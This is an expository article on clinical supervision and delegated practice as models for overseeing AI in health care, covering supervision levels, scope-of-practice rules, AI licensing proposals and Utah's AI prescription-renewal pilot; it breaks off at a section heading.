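# Clinical supervision and delegated practice as models for overseeing AI

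## How clinical supervision works and why AI policy looks to it

In clinical supervision, an experienced health professional guides, checks and answers for the work of someone less qualified or differently qualified. Hospitals train doctors this way, and much of everyday medicine, nursing and psychotherapy depends on it. The supervised work is called delegated practice, which one person does under the authority of another, who keeps some responsibility for it.

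Since 2022 legal scholars, physicians and policy institutes have proposed that AI systems in health care should also work under supervision, and by 2026 state lawmakers were putting versions of the idea into bills. Medicine has long let people work before anyone fully trusts them, and clinical AI systems are in roughly the same position. But a supervisor who is legally responsible for the work may not actually review it. A physician can sign a record without opening it, or open it and accept what it says without checking. Whether clinical supervision is worth copying depends on how many mistakes supervisors catch in practice.

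### An ordinary case

In a hypothetical case, a physician assistant has worked for three years at a family practice in Arizona. Physician assistants have less medical training than doctors but may examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. She sees a man with a sore, swollen calf, decides he has pulled a muscle, prescribes an anti-inflammatory and sends him home. The physician who employs her is at another clinic that day and never meets him.

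Arizona law lets a physician assistant see a patient without the supervising physician in the room or following the visit in real time. As MICA, an insurer of physicians, explains in *Physician Assistant Supervision Requirements in Arizona*, an assistant with fewer than 8,000 hours of clinical practice must have a supervision agreement with a physician. Three years of full-time work comes to about 6,240 hours, so an assistant with that much experience still needs an agreement. A physician who employs and supervises an assistant is legally responsible for the assistant's negligence.

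If the patient's calf held a blood clot, supervision would help him only if the physician opened the record, saw that a pulled muscle was a doubtful reading of the findings, and reached him in time. The signed agreement doesn't guarantee any of these steps. According to MICA, Arizona does require the physician to record and review every prescription an assistant writes for Schedule II or III controlled substances, which include most opioids but not anti-inflammatories.

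Other regulators leave more to judgment. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Physician Supervision of Other Licensed Health Care Professionals* (2007) holds that the physician always keeps ultimate responsibility for the quality of care. It lists nine factors that determine the right amount of supervision, but sets no figure for any of them. They include the number of supervisees, their training and experience, their distance from the physician, and how long they and the physician have worked together.

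Physician assistants are one group among several who work like this in the United States:

- Residents, who are doctors in specialty training, treat patients under an attending physician.
- Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced clinical training, and physician assistants diagnose and prescribe, with a degree of physician involvement that varies by state.
- Nurse anesthetists give anesthesia, and Medicare's hospital rules call for a physician to supervise them unless the state has opted out.
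- Pharmacy technicians count, pack and label medicines, and a pharmacist usually checks the result before the patient gets it.
- Trainee therapists see clients alone and later talk the sessions over with a licensed supervisor, who in most cases did not watch them.

Residents and trainee therapists work under supervision chiefly because they have to learn. Olle ten Cate, a medical education researcher quoted in the American Medical Association's *What does it mean to be supervised?*, calls it a paradox that patients deserve experienced clinicians but clinicians only gain experience by treating patients. Technicians, assistants and nurse practitioners more often work under supervision so that one physician or pharmacist can serve more people. Proposals for AI draw on both motives, which can conflict because teachers want time with each case, and a practice that delegates to see more patients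 tries to reduce that time.

### Supervision, delegation and collaboration

*National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, defines delegation as allowing someone to perform a specific activity beyond their traditional role. Routine work within the role is called an assignment instead. The nurse who delegates stays accountable for the patient overall, and the person who accepts the task is responsible for carrying it out correctly.

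Supervision is what the person in charge does during and after a task. In the nursing guidelines, it is one of five conditions of sound delegation. The nurse monitors the activity, follows up when it is finished, evaluates how the patient did and is ready to step in. Ten Cate's definition is broader and includes guidance and support as well as making sure that the work is correct and safe, all "from a position of being in charge."

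Statutes tend to define supervision more minimally. An older Minnesota law on physician assistants, *Minnesota Statutes 2011 147A.01* (2011), defined it as overseeing the assistant's activities and accepting responsibility for them. It was enough that the physician and assistant could easily reach each other by telephone or radio. The definition combines oversight, which takes time every day, with accepting responsibility, which a physician can do once with a signature.

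Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, sort state rules for nurse practitioners into three groups. In "full practice" states, nurse practitioners work without physician oversight. In "reduced practice" states, they collaborate with a physician on equal or near-equal terms. In "restricted practice" states, they are subordinates whose authority the physician delegates. Both of the stricter regimes rest on a written agreement that sets out what the nurse practitioner may do and how the physician will oversee it, so they differ more in the working relationship than in the paperwork.

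Laws on physician assistants have been moving from the word "supervision" to the softer "collaboration". Utah made this change in 2021 and requires collaboration only of assistants with under 10,000 hours of practice, according to MICA. A Washington State statute, in a text effective from January 2025, defines collaboration as how assistants interact with, consult or refer to other members of the health care team, and leaves its degree to the practice. But the statute also describes a "collaboration agreement" as a document about how the assistant is supervised, so the change of label may be a poor guide to what happens in the clinic. The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca, who has signed many such agreements, argues in *The shifting meaning of supervision in modern health care* (2026) that the older words no longer match the practice. In much of modern health care, Lesaca writes, availability has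 replaced presence and documentation has replaced engagement. This is one physician's opinion, but the weakness Lesaca describes is the one that matters most for AI.

### Levels of supervision

Residency training has the most explicit vocabulary for how close a supervisor must be. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programs, requires them to use the three levels of supervision set out in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026).

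| Level | Where the supervising physician is | When the physician sees the work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the room for the key portions of the encounter, or monitoring it live by video or similar means | As it happens |
| Indirect | Elsewhere, but immediately available for guidance and able to come and supervise directly | When the resident asks, or the physician decides to look |
| Oversight | Available to review the case and give feedback | After the care, if at all |

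First-year residents must start under direct supervision with the physician physically present. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and acute the patient's condition is, so the same resident may work alone on a routine admission and under close supervision an hour later. The attending physician remains ultimately responsible. In *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), the ACGME proposed a major revision that would keep all three levels and require each program to have a written policy on which level applies to which activity.

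Only direct supervision guarantees that the supervisor sees any of the resident's work. Oversight, as defined, requires the physician to be *available* to review what the resident did, but sets no number of cases to review. Individual programs set their own review requirements. In the clinical informatics fellowship at the University of South Florida, the USF policy (2023) requires faculty to validate a fellow's decisions immediately under indirect supervision. Under oversight, faculty validate only major decisions, in regularly scheduled sessions.

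The word "oversight" can mislead anyone moving between the two fields. In residency it means the loosest of the three levels of supervision, while in AI law "human oversight" covers any human role, from approving each output to holding a stop button.

### Why the comparison with AI arose

One reason is that AI systems have begun to do work that the law reserves for licensed people. In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot, after the state waived its rules under a "regulatory sandbox". The chatbot asks about the patient's medicines and history, checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. As of July, doctors were reviewing every order and the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).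 The pilot covers nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* (2026) from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. By October, three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in the state, as Bruce (2026) notes in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

A second reason is dissatisfaction with regulating medical software as a device. Morrell and colleagues made this case before chatbots reached the clinic. Regulators who monitor a device after its release depend on reports of harm, but by an estimate Morrell and colleagues cite, only 0.5 percent of device incidents are ever reported. Patients who use an autonomous product directly cannot judge its performance as a physician could. And data that arrive after a bad treatment cannot prevent it. Morrell and colleagues therefore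 proposed treating such a product as a "physician extender", a term for nurse practitioners and others who extend a doctor's reach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would decide whether each product may run independently, under a "collaborative protocol" or under a stricter "supervisory protocol", with the rules for nurse practitioners in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida as templates. Under either protocol, trained physicians in the same specialty would oversee the product at the practice that uses it.

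Generative AI strengthened the argument. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes the reasoning of Eric Bressman and co-authors, including Shachar. They argue that device review suits a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, such as one that classifies lung lesions, but works much less well for a system with many skills that one company builds, another adapts and a third extends with plug-ins. They therefore proposed licensing AI much as states license clinicians.

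Engineers have also used clinical supervision as a model for overseeing AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients under oversight modeled on the supervision of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The system may not give a patient any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It writes up the case and drafts a message, and a physician later edits and approves the draft or follows up with the patient directly. In 60 simulated consultations with actors, this arrangement produced better final decisions than the same arrangement with human clinicians doing the interviews, although the researchers caution that the unfamiliar format probably made the clinicians perform worse than they normally would. Physicians have supervised other clinicians for decades, but the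 researchers found no standardized protocol to copy and had to devise the steps themselves.

The law has the same gap. The EU AI Act and FDA guidance both require human oversight of high-risk AI, as *From Agents to Governance* notes, but the requirement is not specific enough for a clinician to act on. Neither specifies how many of a medical system's outputs a person must read, or how carefully. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* points out that oversight also requires someone with the time and authority to do it. Policymakers looked to medicine for the missing details and found some. But the AMA concedes that, outside training programs, medicine has no consistent standards even for supervising physicians.

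### A yardstick for supervision

Since the word "supervision" settles so little, it helps to ask what any given arrangement would catch. Suppose a supervisee handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. The number of errors that supervision corrects is then

**N × e × v × d × a**

where v is the share of the work that someone reviews, d is the chance that the reviewer notices an error in a reviewed case, and a is the chance that a noticed error gets corrected. The product v × d × a is the error capture rate, the share of the supervisee's errors that supervision finds and puts right. In the Arizona practice, v is whether the physician opens the record, d whether she suspects a clot, and a whether she reaches the patient in time.

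In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with e = 2%, d = 50% and a = 90%, the supervisee makes 20 errors. If the supervisor reviews every case, she notices 10 errors and corrects 9, so 11 get through even though most people would call this full human review. If she reviews a random 10% of cases, on average she sees 2 of the errors, notices 1 and corrects 0.9. Such a sample can help her estimate the supervisee's error rate, but it protects very few patients.

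The factors also affect one another. A physician who has to read ten times as many records will read each one faster, so a rise in v can lower d. If d falls to 10%, review of all 1,000 cases corrects fewer than 2 errors. If a supervisor instead reviewed only the riskiest tenth of the cases, and that tenth contained half of the errors, the review would correct 4 or 5 at the original d. (For a targeted sample like this, v is the share of errors under review, not the share of cases.) This matters for AI because companies hope for a very large N per physician. Doctronic's co-founder told ABC News that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today.

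When the supervisee is a machine, *d* is likely to stay well below 100%. Clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even with explanatory tools meant to expose the flaws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work it describes, blames gaps in knowledge, rushed working conditions and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence). Medical schools can fill the gaps in knowledge, but Price expects the bias to persist. The value of *a* depends mostly on timing, because a supervisor who reads the record a week later may notice an error but be unable to undo it.

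Reviewers also introduce errors into correct work, which the formula above leaves out. In the example, 980 cases were already correct. If the supervisor wrongly changes 1 in 100 of the correct cases she reviews, full review adds about 10 errors while removing 9, and the patients as a group are slightly worse off. Sampling does not change that balance, because a smaller v reduces the gains and losses equally. A more accurate supervisee makes it worse. With e at 0.2%, there are only 2 errors to find, and the same reviewer would correct about one of them and still introduce about 10 new ones. These counts give every error equal weight, however, and one missed clot may well outweigh ten needless dose changes.

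## Limits on what may be delegated: scope of practice and licences for AI

Supervisors miss errors when they review work, and sometimes they add new ones. A limit on what the supervisee may do avoids both problems for the cases it excludes. If the family practice in Arizona had sent every patient with a swollen calf to a physician, nobody would have had to catch the assistant's mistake.

A practitioner's scope of practice is the list of acts she may lawfully perform, with the conditions on each. Every proposal to license AI for clinical work includes some version of this list. The proposals differ on who writes it and how to tell when a case has moved outside it.

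### How a scope rule works

Several bodies write the scope of a single practitioner, each within the limits that the one before it set. Arkansas is a good example. As Morrell and colleagues recorded its rules in 2022, a nurse practitioner there worked under these layers, to which a hospital adds its own:

1. A statute sets up the profession and its discipline. In Arkansas, if a nurse practitioner's arrangement with a physician led to complaints, the state medical board could review the part that either of them had played.
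2. The state board of nursing decided which acts nurse practitioners might perform, and made a written agreement with a physician a condition of practice.
3. The nurse practitioner and the physician wrote that agreement, including the drugs she might prescribe. They had to keep it on site and show it to the board on request.
4. A formulary, or list of permitted drugs, limits her prescribing. Arkansas did not let these agreements cover controlled substances.
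5. A hospital grants her privileges for specific procedures, reviews her results, and can suspend a privilege if it has concerns about safety.

An act falls within her scope only if every layer allows it:

**scope = statute ∩ board rules ∩ agreement ∩ formulary ∩ privileges**

Each new layer can only narrow what the clinician may do. The legislature can therefore set broad limits, because the people who set the narrower ones have seen her work. A physician who knows that a new colleague is weak on heart rhythms can leave that work out of the agreement, whereas a statute can't be tailored to one person.

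States differ mostly in how much of this they require. The table lists the three regimes alongside the rules for AI that Morrell and colleagues derived from them.

| Regime and example state | Rule for a nurse practitioner | Proposed rule for an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Full practice (Massachusetts) | She practices in the clinical categories in which she holds certification, with no physician oversight | It performs the functions the FDA has allowed, for the patients the FDA has allowed, with no physician oversight |
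| Reduced practice (Arkansas) | She performs acts the nursing board has approved, under a collaborative agreement | Physicians choose which of the allowed functions to switch on and how much to check |
| Restricted practice (Florida) | She performs only the functions in a supervisory protocol, and the physician directs the course of treatment | A physician reviews every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect |

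States that allow full practice still restrict some riskier acts, and the nursing board can discipline anyone who exceeds those limits. Morrell and colleagues also left out parts of Massachusetts and Florida law that didn't fit the scheme, so the table makes state law look simpler than it is.

### Three tiers for AI products

To show how the tiers differ, Morrell and colleagues imagine a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a supervisory protocol, she would review every prescription in advance. This requirement is much stricter than the Florida wording it is based on, which has the physician direct treatment but does not mention approving each decision.

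The FDA would choose the tier based partly on how serious the condition is. Products for non-serious conditions could run independently, products for serious ones would need at least a collaborative protocol, and products for critical ones would always need a supervisory protocol. The agency would also consider how good the evidence for the product is and whether its training data come from patients like those it will treat. Morrell and colleagues give no method for weighing these factors, so two reviewers could reasonably place the same product in different tiers.

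Within the limits set by the FDA, the physician would decide what the product may do. Manufacturers would have to let a practice turn each of a product's functions on or off, and the protocol would record the settings. For instance, a physician could let the product treat ordinary high blood pressure alone but involve herself more closely when the patient has recently had a heart attack. If the product ran outside its protocol, a state medical board could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to sign another.

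### Licensing AI as a clinician

Morrell and colleagues treat the AI as a product that the FDA clears. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), by Bressman, Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra, instead proposes licensing it. According to Penn LDI, which compares the plan to a human clinician's career, the AI would first have to pass tests of predefined competencies, similar to a national board examination, and then a supervised pilot at an accredited center. Its license would specify its approved functions (such as reading images), the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. A hospital's AI committee would grant local privileges within that scope, and could withdraw a privilege or switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold. The AI would retake an updated version of the tests each year.

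This plan keeps the inner layers of the Arkansas example, where people close to the work can tighten the limits, and divides the outer layers among regulators. Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would run the system, but the FDA could keep assessing products before release, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want Congress to create one new body, an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how the framework would apply to an AI model that provides primary care at a rural health center. The model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which most American doctors take,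 and on any relevant specialty exams. After a supervised period, it would get a license lasting a year or two for a defined scope in that one setting. The scope could include interviewing patients and suggesting next steps, while any prescription would still need a clinician.

Under this plan, federal certification would bind the states. Bergman would have them leave competence testing to the federal office and concentrate on scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. But the states are already acting without Congress. Their legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

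### A license for the company

The most ambitious state proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. The institute circulated it in January 2026 as the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) and later renamed it. Under the August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a company holds the license. Whether a service needs a license depends on its autonomy and the severity of the patient's condition. Each license carries a "modifier" for autonomy, from L0 (exempt, but licensed by choice) to L3 (fully autonomous).

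| Condition | Gives information | Suggests options | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical and time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 | L2 | L3 |

Severity affects who needs a license but does not limit the AI's autonomy. Every entry in the last column is L3, so a company that met the safety benchmarks could run an AI that treats critical conditions without a human supervising each case. Morrell and colleagues would require a physician to approve every decision the same AI made.

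A separate clause places an act within the AI's scope if neither the statute nor the license rules it out, if it fits the model's validated specifications, training data and intended use "as submitted" to the regulator, and if it meets the standard of care of a reasonable human clinician in the same specialty. The second condition lets the company draft much of the scope itself, much as if a nurse practitioner wrote her own collaborative agreement and filed it with the state. The AI may not prescribe controlled substances, a firm limit that carries over from nursing.

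The regulator can narrow an individual licensee's scope during a two-year provisional period. Narrowing it for all licensees is much harder. A rule that does so needs written findings of substantial evidence of a risk to patients, proof that no milder rule would do, and the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board. That means six votes, so any four members can block the rule. Four seats are reserved for licensed health professionals, and four go to at-large members with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. Other licensing boards may not restrict reliance on a licensed AI service, so the medical and nursing boards lose the control they have in the Arkansas example.

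The act also has a rule about diagnosis that can undermine limits on scope. It classifies a condition as critical or non-critical by how the patient presents and what information is reasonably available at the time. A company that reasonably relied on that information commits no violation if the condition later proves to be something else. This avoids judging by hindsight, which would be unfair to any clinician. But suppose the regulator restricts an AI service to non-critical conditions, and the man with the swollen calf consults it. If the AI mistakes his clot for a pulled muscle, the case looks non-critical and stays within the service's scope. The limit fails to protect him because applying it correctly requires the diagnosis that the AI got wrong.

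Iowa considered an early version in *House Study Bill 766* (2026), which would have created a board of autonomous medical practice with the power to grant and revoke licenses. The bill reserved one of the board's eleven seats for a physician, one for a nurse and four for at-large experts. Any general restriction on scope would have needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so here too the at-large members could have blocked it.

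The Iowa bill was looser than the August model act in the exception it made to limits on licensees. Both texts let the regulator restrict a licensee to certain places, certain conditions or a maximum number of patients, or make physicians review its first cases. Both make an exception for consenting patients with a particular need, such as those who live in a shortage area or have several chronic illnesses, if a physician refers them or attests to the need. The model act's exception lifts only the limits on place, volume and site, while the Iowa bill's lifted all of them, apparently including the limits on conditions and the physician review. Residency programs do the opposite and supervise more closely as cases become more complex.

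A House panel advanced the bill on March 24, 2026, six days after its introduction, but BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) shows no passage in either chamber. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that neither the Iowa bill nor a similar one in Idaho became law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies state legislators with model bills, still carries the text on its site as the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

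Utah is drafting rules closer to the nursing model. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted language in November 2026 that sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it. A directive system may act first, but only under an approved written protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The directive class brings back the written document from the middle of the Arkansas layers, although a protocol for software could cover thousands of patients, while a nurse practitioner's covers one person's practice.

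A federal bill from Representative David Schweikert would let AI count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025).

### Whether passing an examination shows competence

All of these licenses depend on some kind of test. Bergman's version relies most directly on exams written for people, though it adds a supervised period before the AI may practice. The other plans are more flexible about what evidence counts. The Cicero act, for example, would let regulators use error rates, results for subgroups of patients and outcomes in real care.

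Human candidates for a medical licence go through a long training, broadly the same for all doctors, as well as an examination. They attend lectures, dissect, and spend many months on hospital wards under supervision. The examination samples only a small part of what they learned, but it works reasonably well because the same training also taught them a great deal that no question covers. A candidate's score is therefore indirect evidence about abilities that nobody tested. For example, a student who can explain heart failure on paper has almost certainly seen a patient too breathless to finish a sentence, and knows that this is a worrying sign.

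An AI model did not go through that training, so its score can't support the same inference. The model may well have more medical knowledge than any candidate, but its weak points need not be where a person's would be, and a high average can hide them. Suppose an examination covers ten areas equally. One candidate scores about 90% in each. A model scores 99% in nine areas and 9% in the tenth, which also averages 90%. If 40% of a clinic's patients fall into that tenth area, the model will be right in only 63% of the clinic's cases. The example is deliberately extreme, but a licensing rule based on the total score would treat the two candidates as equals.

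The obvious remedy is to set a pass mark for each area. By a standard statistical rule, if a model handles 300 cases of one kind without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate for that kind is below 1%. If general practice were divided into 200 kinds of case, the test would need 60,000 cases. A model could quickly finish an examination this long, which no human could sit, but clinicians would still have to write the cases and agree on the answers, and repeat the exercise when the model changed. Better models don't remove the problem, because showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases of each kind.

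Even then, the examiners choose the kinds of case. They would probably divide cases by organ or disease, as medical textbooks do. But a model might fail when a patient leaves out an embarrassing symptom, or when two notes in the record contradict each other, whatever the disease. Results can also vary between hospitals. Bergman himself uses the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital program that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, to argue that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with another hospital's patients. He rightly wants every health system to validate a tool on its own population, but this means a national examination can't establish competence alone.

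There is also no agreement on what score would be enough. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked at a conference whether 95% accuracy would be acceptable for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. The proposals mostly use human performance as the benchmark. This gives regulators a target number, but a model can match the human average while making quite different mistakes.

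A second problem is that a general-purpose model can produce a fluent answer in any specialty unless someone outside it sets and enforces limits. By contrast, a program built only to classify lung lesions is limited by its design. A nurse practitioner can attempt work beyond her training, but she usually knows when she is doing so, and she risks her licence.

Some limits on an AI's actions are easy to enforce through software. An AI without access to the prescribing system can't prescribe, whatever is said in the conversation, and a pharmacy's computer can enforce the ban on controlled substances by rejecting the order. Limits on conditions or types of patient are much weaker. A rule that an AI may treat only adults with mild asthma depends on recognizing which patients have mild asthma, and the AI often makes that judgment itself. Regulators would do better to define limits in terms of actions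 and use limits on conditions as a secondary safeguard, backed by a human check.

Even a narrow task, such as renewing an existing prescription, can involve more judgment than it seems to. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the state's renewal pilot because renewals call for clinical reassessment. Anderson similarly said that a patient's latest blood results might be a reason to change the drug.

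### Objections from the professions and the case from access

Physicians' groups have objected to licensing a machine and to the lack of a human check. When Iowa's bill came before House lawmakers, Dennis Tibben of the Iowa Independent Physician Group argued that the licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. He also said that a person with health care training must serve "as a safety check", especially while the models are so new. The only speaker in favor was a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

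According to the American Medical Association (AMA), its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In October the AMA published a framework for AI that takes over clinical functions, which seems to allow more than assistive use. A footnote defines the framework's term "licensure" as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". Under this definition, a state could approve an AI system to read retinal scans without making the system or its maker a practitioner of medicine. In November the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* ruled out licensing AI as a physician.

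The national nursing guidelines let a nurse delegate a task but not the clinical judgment that goes with it. Deciding whether a patient needs a doctor takes clinical judgment, so a nurse who relied on an AI to decide would be delegating what the guidelines require her to keep. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, has campaigned against hospital AI that replaces nurses' judgment at the bedside.

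The proposers answer that patients are already going without care. The Cicero Institute calls shortages and waiting times "present harms" and suspects the professions of protecting their income. Its act includes a finding that regulation must protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Azra Bihorac, the physician who publishes Nonalgorithmic, replies that the act's cap on damages and its two-thirds rule plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both accusations seem fair, but we can't judge from them how safe the services would be.

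Bergman makes a more careful case for access. He argues that AI that helps existing clinicians work faster can add only limited capacity, because there are only so many clinicians and higher volumes burn them out. In his view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision could make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. If he is right, an AI visit should in many places be compared with a wait of several weeks. Patients facing that wait might be better off with the AI even if its error rate would be unacceptable in a well-staffed practice.

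The proposers' favourite precedent is the nurse practitioner. Physicians' groups, including the AMA, said that independent nurse practitioners would endanger patients, but a systematic review cited by Morrell and colleagues found that full practice laws improved access without lowering quality. Morrell and colleagues expect AI to bring similar benefits on a larger scale, since software can see many patients at once and a nurse practitioner sees one at a time. This history is a good reason not to accept the professions' warnings without evidence, but it is weaker evidence that AI will turn out the same way, because the nurse practitioners in those studies had accredited training and certification. A blind spot in widely used software also affects everyone who uses it, not just one practitioner's patients.

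The argument that AI will improve access to care is also hard to reconcile with limits on its scope. Morrell and colleagues assume that nearly every AI product will work where a physician is available to oversee it, and Bergman's AI hands a case to a human when it looks serious or falls outside its scope. But Bergman's example is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. Even if an AI there recognizes its limits perfectly, there may be nobody nearby to take the patient. The Iowa bill would have dealt with this by lifting the limits for patients in shortage areas, who are also the least likely to have a doctor nearby if the AI makes a mistake.

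## Release in stages: from full review to spot checks

A scope of practice determines which cases a supervisee may take, but not how closely those cases should be checked or when the checking can stop. Medical training starts with close supervision and relaxes it one task at a time, as the trainee builds a record. Utah is trying the same method on Doctronic's prescription chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved program to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

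### How trainees earn independence

Residency programs used to tie a trainee's independence mostly to the calendar. A third-year resident worked with less supervision than a first-year resident because she was in her third year. In 2005 Olle ten Cate proposed tying it to tasks. He divided a specialty into "entrustable professional activities", pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over whole, such as admitting a patient with pneumonia or draining fluid from the abdomen. For each activity the program makes a separate entrustment decision: it decides, from observed performance, whether the trainee may now do this task with less supervision. The usual scale has five levels:

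1. The trainee watches.
2. She does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. She does it with a supervisor close by, who comes when she calls.
4. She does it alone.
5. She supervises others.

The same resident may be at level 4 for pneumonia and level 2 for draining fluid. To move up in draining fluid, she would do it several times with an attending physician at the bedside. Each attending notes how much help she needed, and may ask what she would do if the fluid came out bloody. One supervisor can then let her do tonight's case alone, but a lasting promotion requires observations by several people, on several patients, and a formal decision. In US residencies, a committee of at least three faculty members reviews each resident's evaluations at least twice a year and advises the program director, who makes the final decision.

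Supervisors observe a resident perform any one activity only a few times, perhaps ten or twenty, which is too few to prove a low error rate. They accept so few because in each case they also see whether she prepares, admits mistakes, and knows when she is out of her depth. Researchers on entrustment therefore consider honesty, reliability and humility alongside skill. Humility does much to keep patients safe. A resident who phones whenever she is unsure can work at level 3 even with large gaps in her knowledge.

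### The terms of the Utah pilot

Doctronic needed a waiver because Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed people. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time and study the results. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, set a term of 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. The service opened in January 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described it in November as still available to patients.

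Under the Utah waiver, the AI may authorize renewals, and the state's licensing division will not pursue this as unlicensed practice. The division also agrees not to discipline the clinician whose name goes on the prescription, as long as this clinician only relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or with another provider. A pharmacist can normally assume that the clinician named on a prescription judged the drug to be right for the patient, but once the waiver's early reviews end, a renewal can go out under a clinician's name without anyone having checked it. The waiver therefore permits supervision in name only, which other arrangements drift into, although patients keep their right to sue.

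The AI may renew only drugs on a list of about 190 drugs in nine classes. They range from vitamin D, antihistamines and birth control pills to antidepressants, heart failure drugs and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start a drug or change a dose.

A patient who wants a refill proves her identity, uploads a photograph of the bottle or its label, and pays $4. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days.

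The system must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex for the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees a notice that the renewal came from an AI. But patients and pharmacists will mostly step in only when something looks wrong to them, so much depends on the AI recognizing difficult cases, which is its closest equivalent to the humility that supervisors look for in a resident.

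Part 3C of Schedule B, the company's proposal within the agreement, sets out how physicians check the AI's work.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

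Published accounts of these numbers conflict. Schedule B and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) both count 250 patients. But Deseret News (2026) reported that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine drug classes before it can leave phase one, and Nonalgorithmic also gives 250 requests per group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the phase-two review as a 10% sample, but Schedule B requires review of all cases in that phase.

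The office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so the state may have changed the count after signing. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, although more than 250 patients had probably contacted it by then. This suggests that the state did change the count, though it may have held the pilot back for other reasons.

Schedule B lists what Doctronic will measure in each phase, chiefly how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no passing score. Residency committees often have no single pass mark either, but their members don't work for the resident, whereas Doctronic's own physicians review the AI's cases. The company reports the results, and Utah's AI office decides whether to move to the next phase. The Associated Press reported in the July story carried by ABC News that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of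 them doctors, oversees the program.

Each month the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints, along with excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but the reporting clause doesn't require it to look for harm, for example by phoning every patient a month later. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should also tell the public each quarter which phase a pilot is in and when it moved there.

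### The medical board's objection

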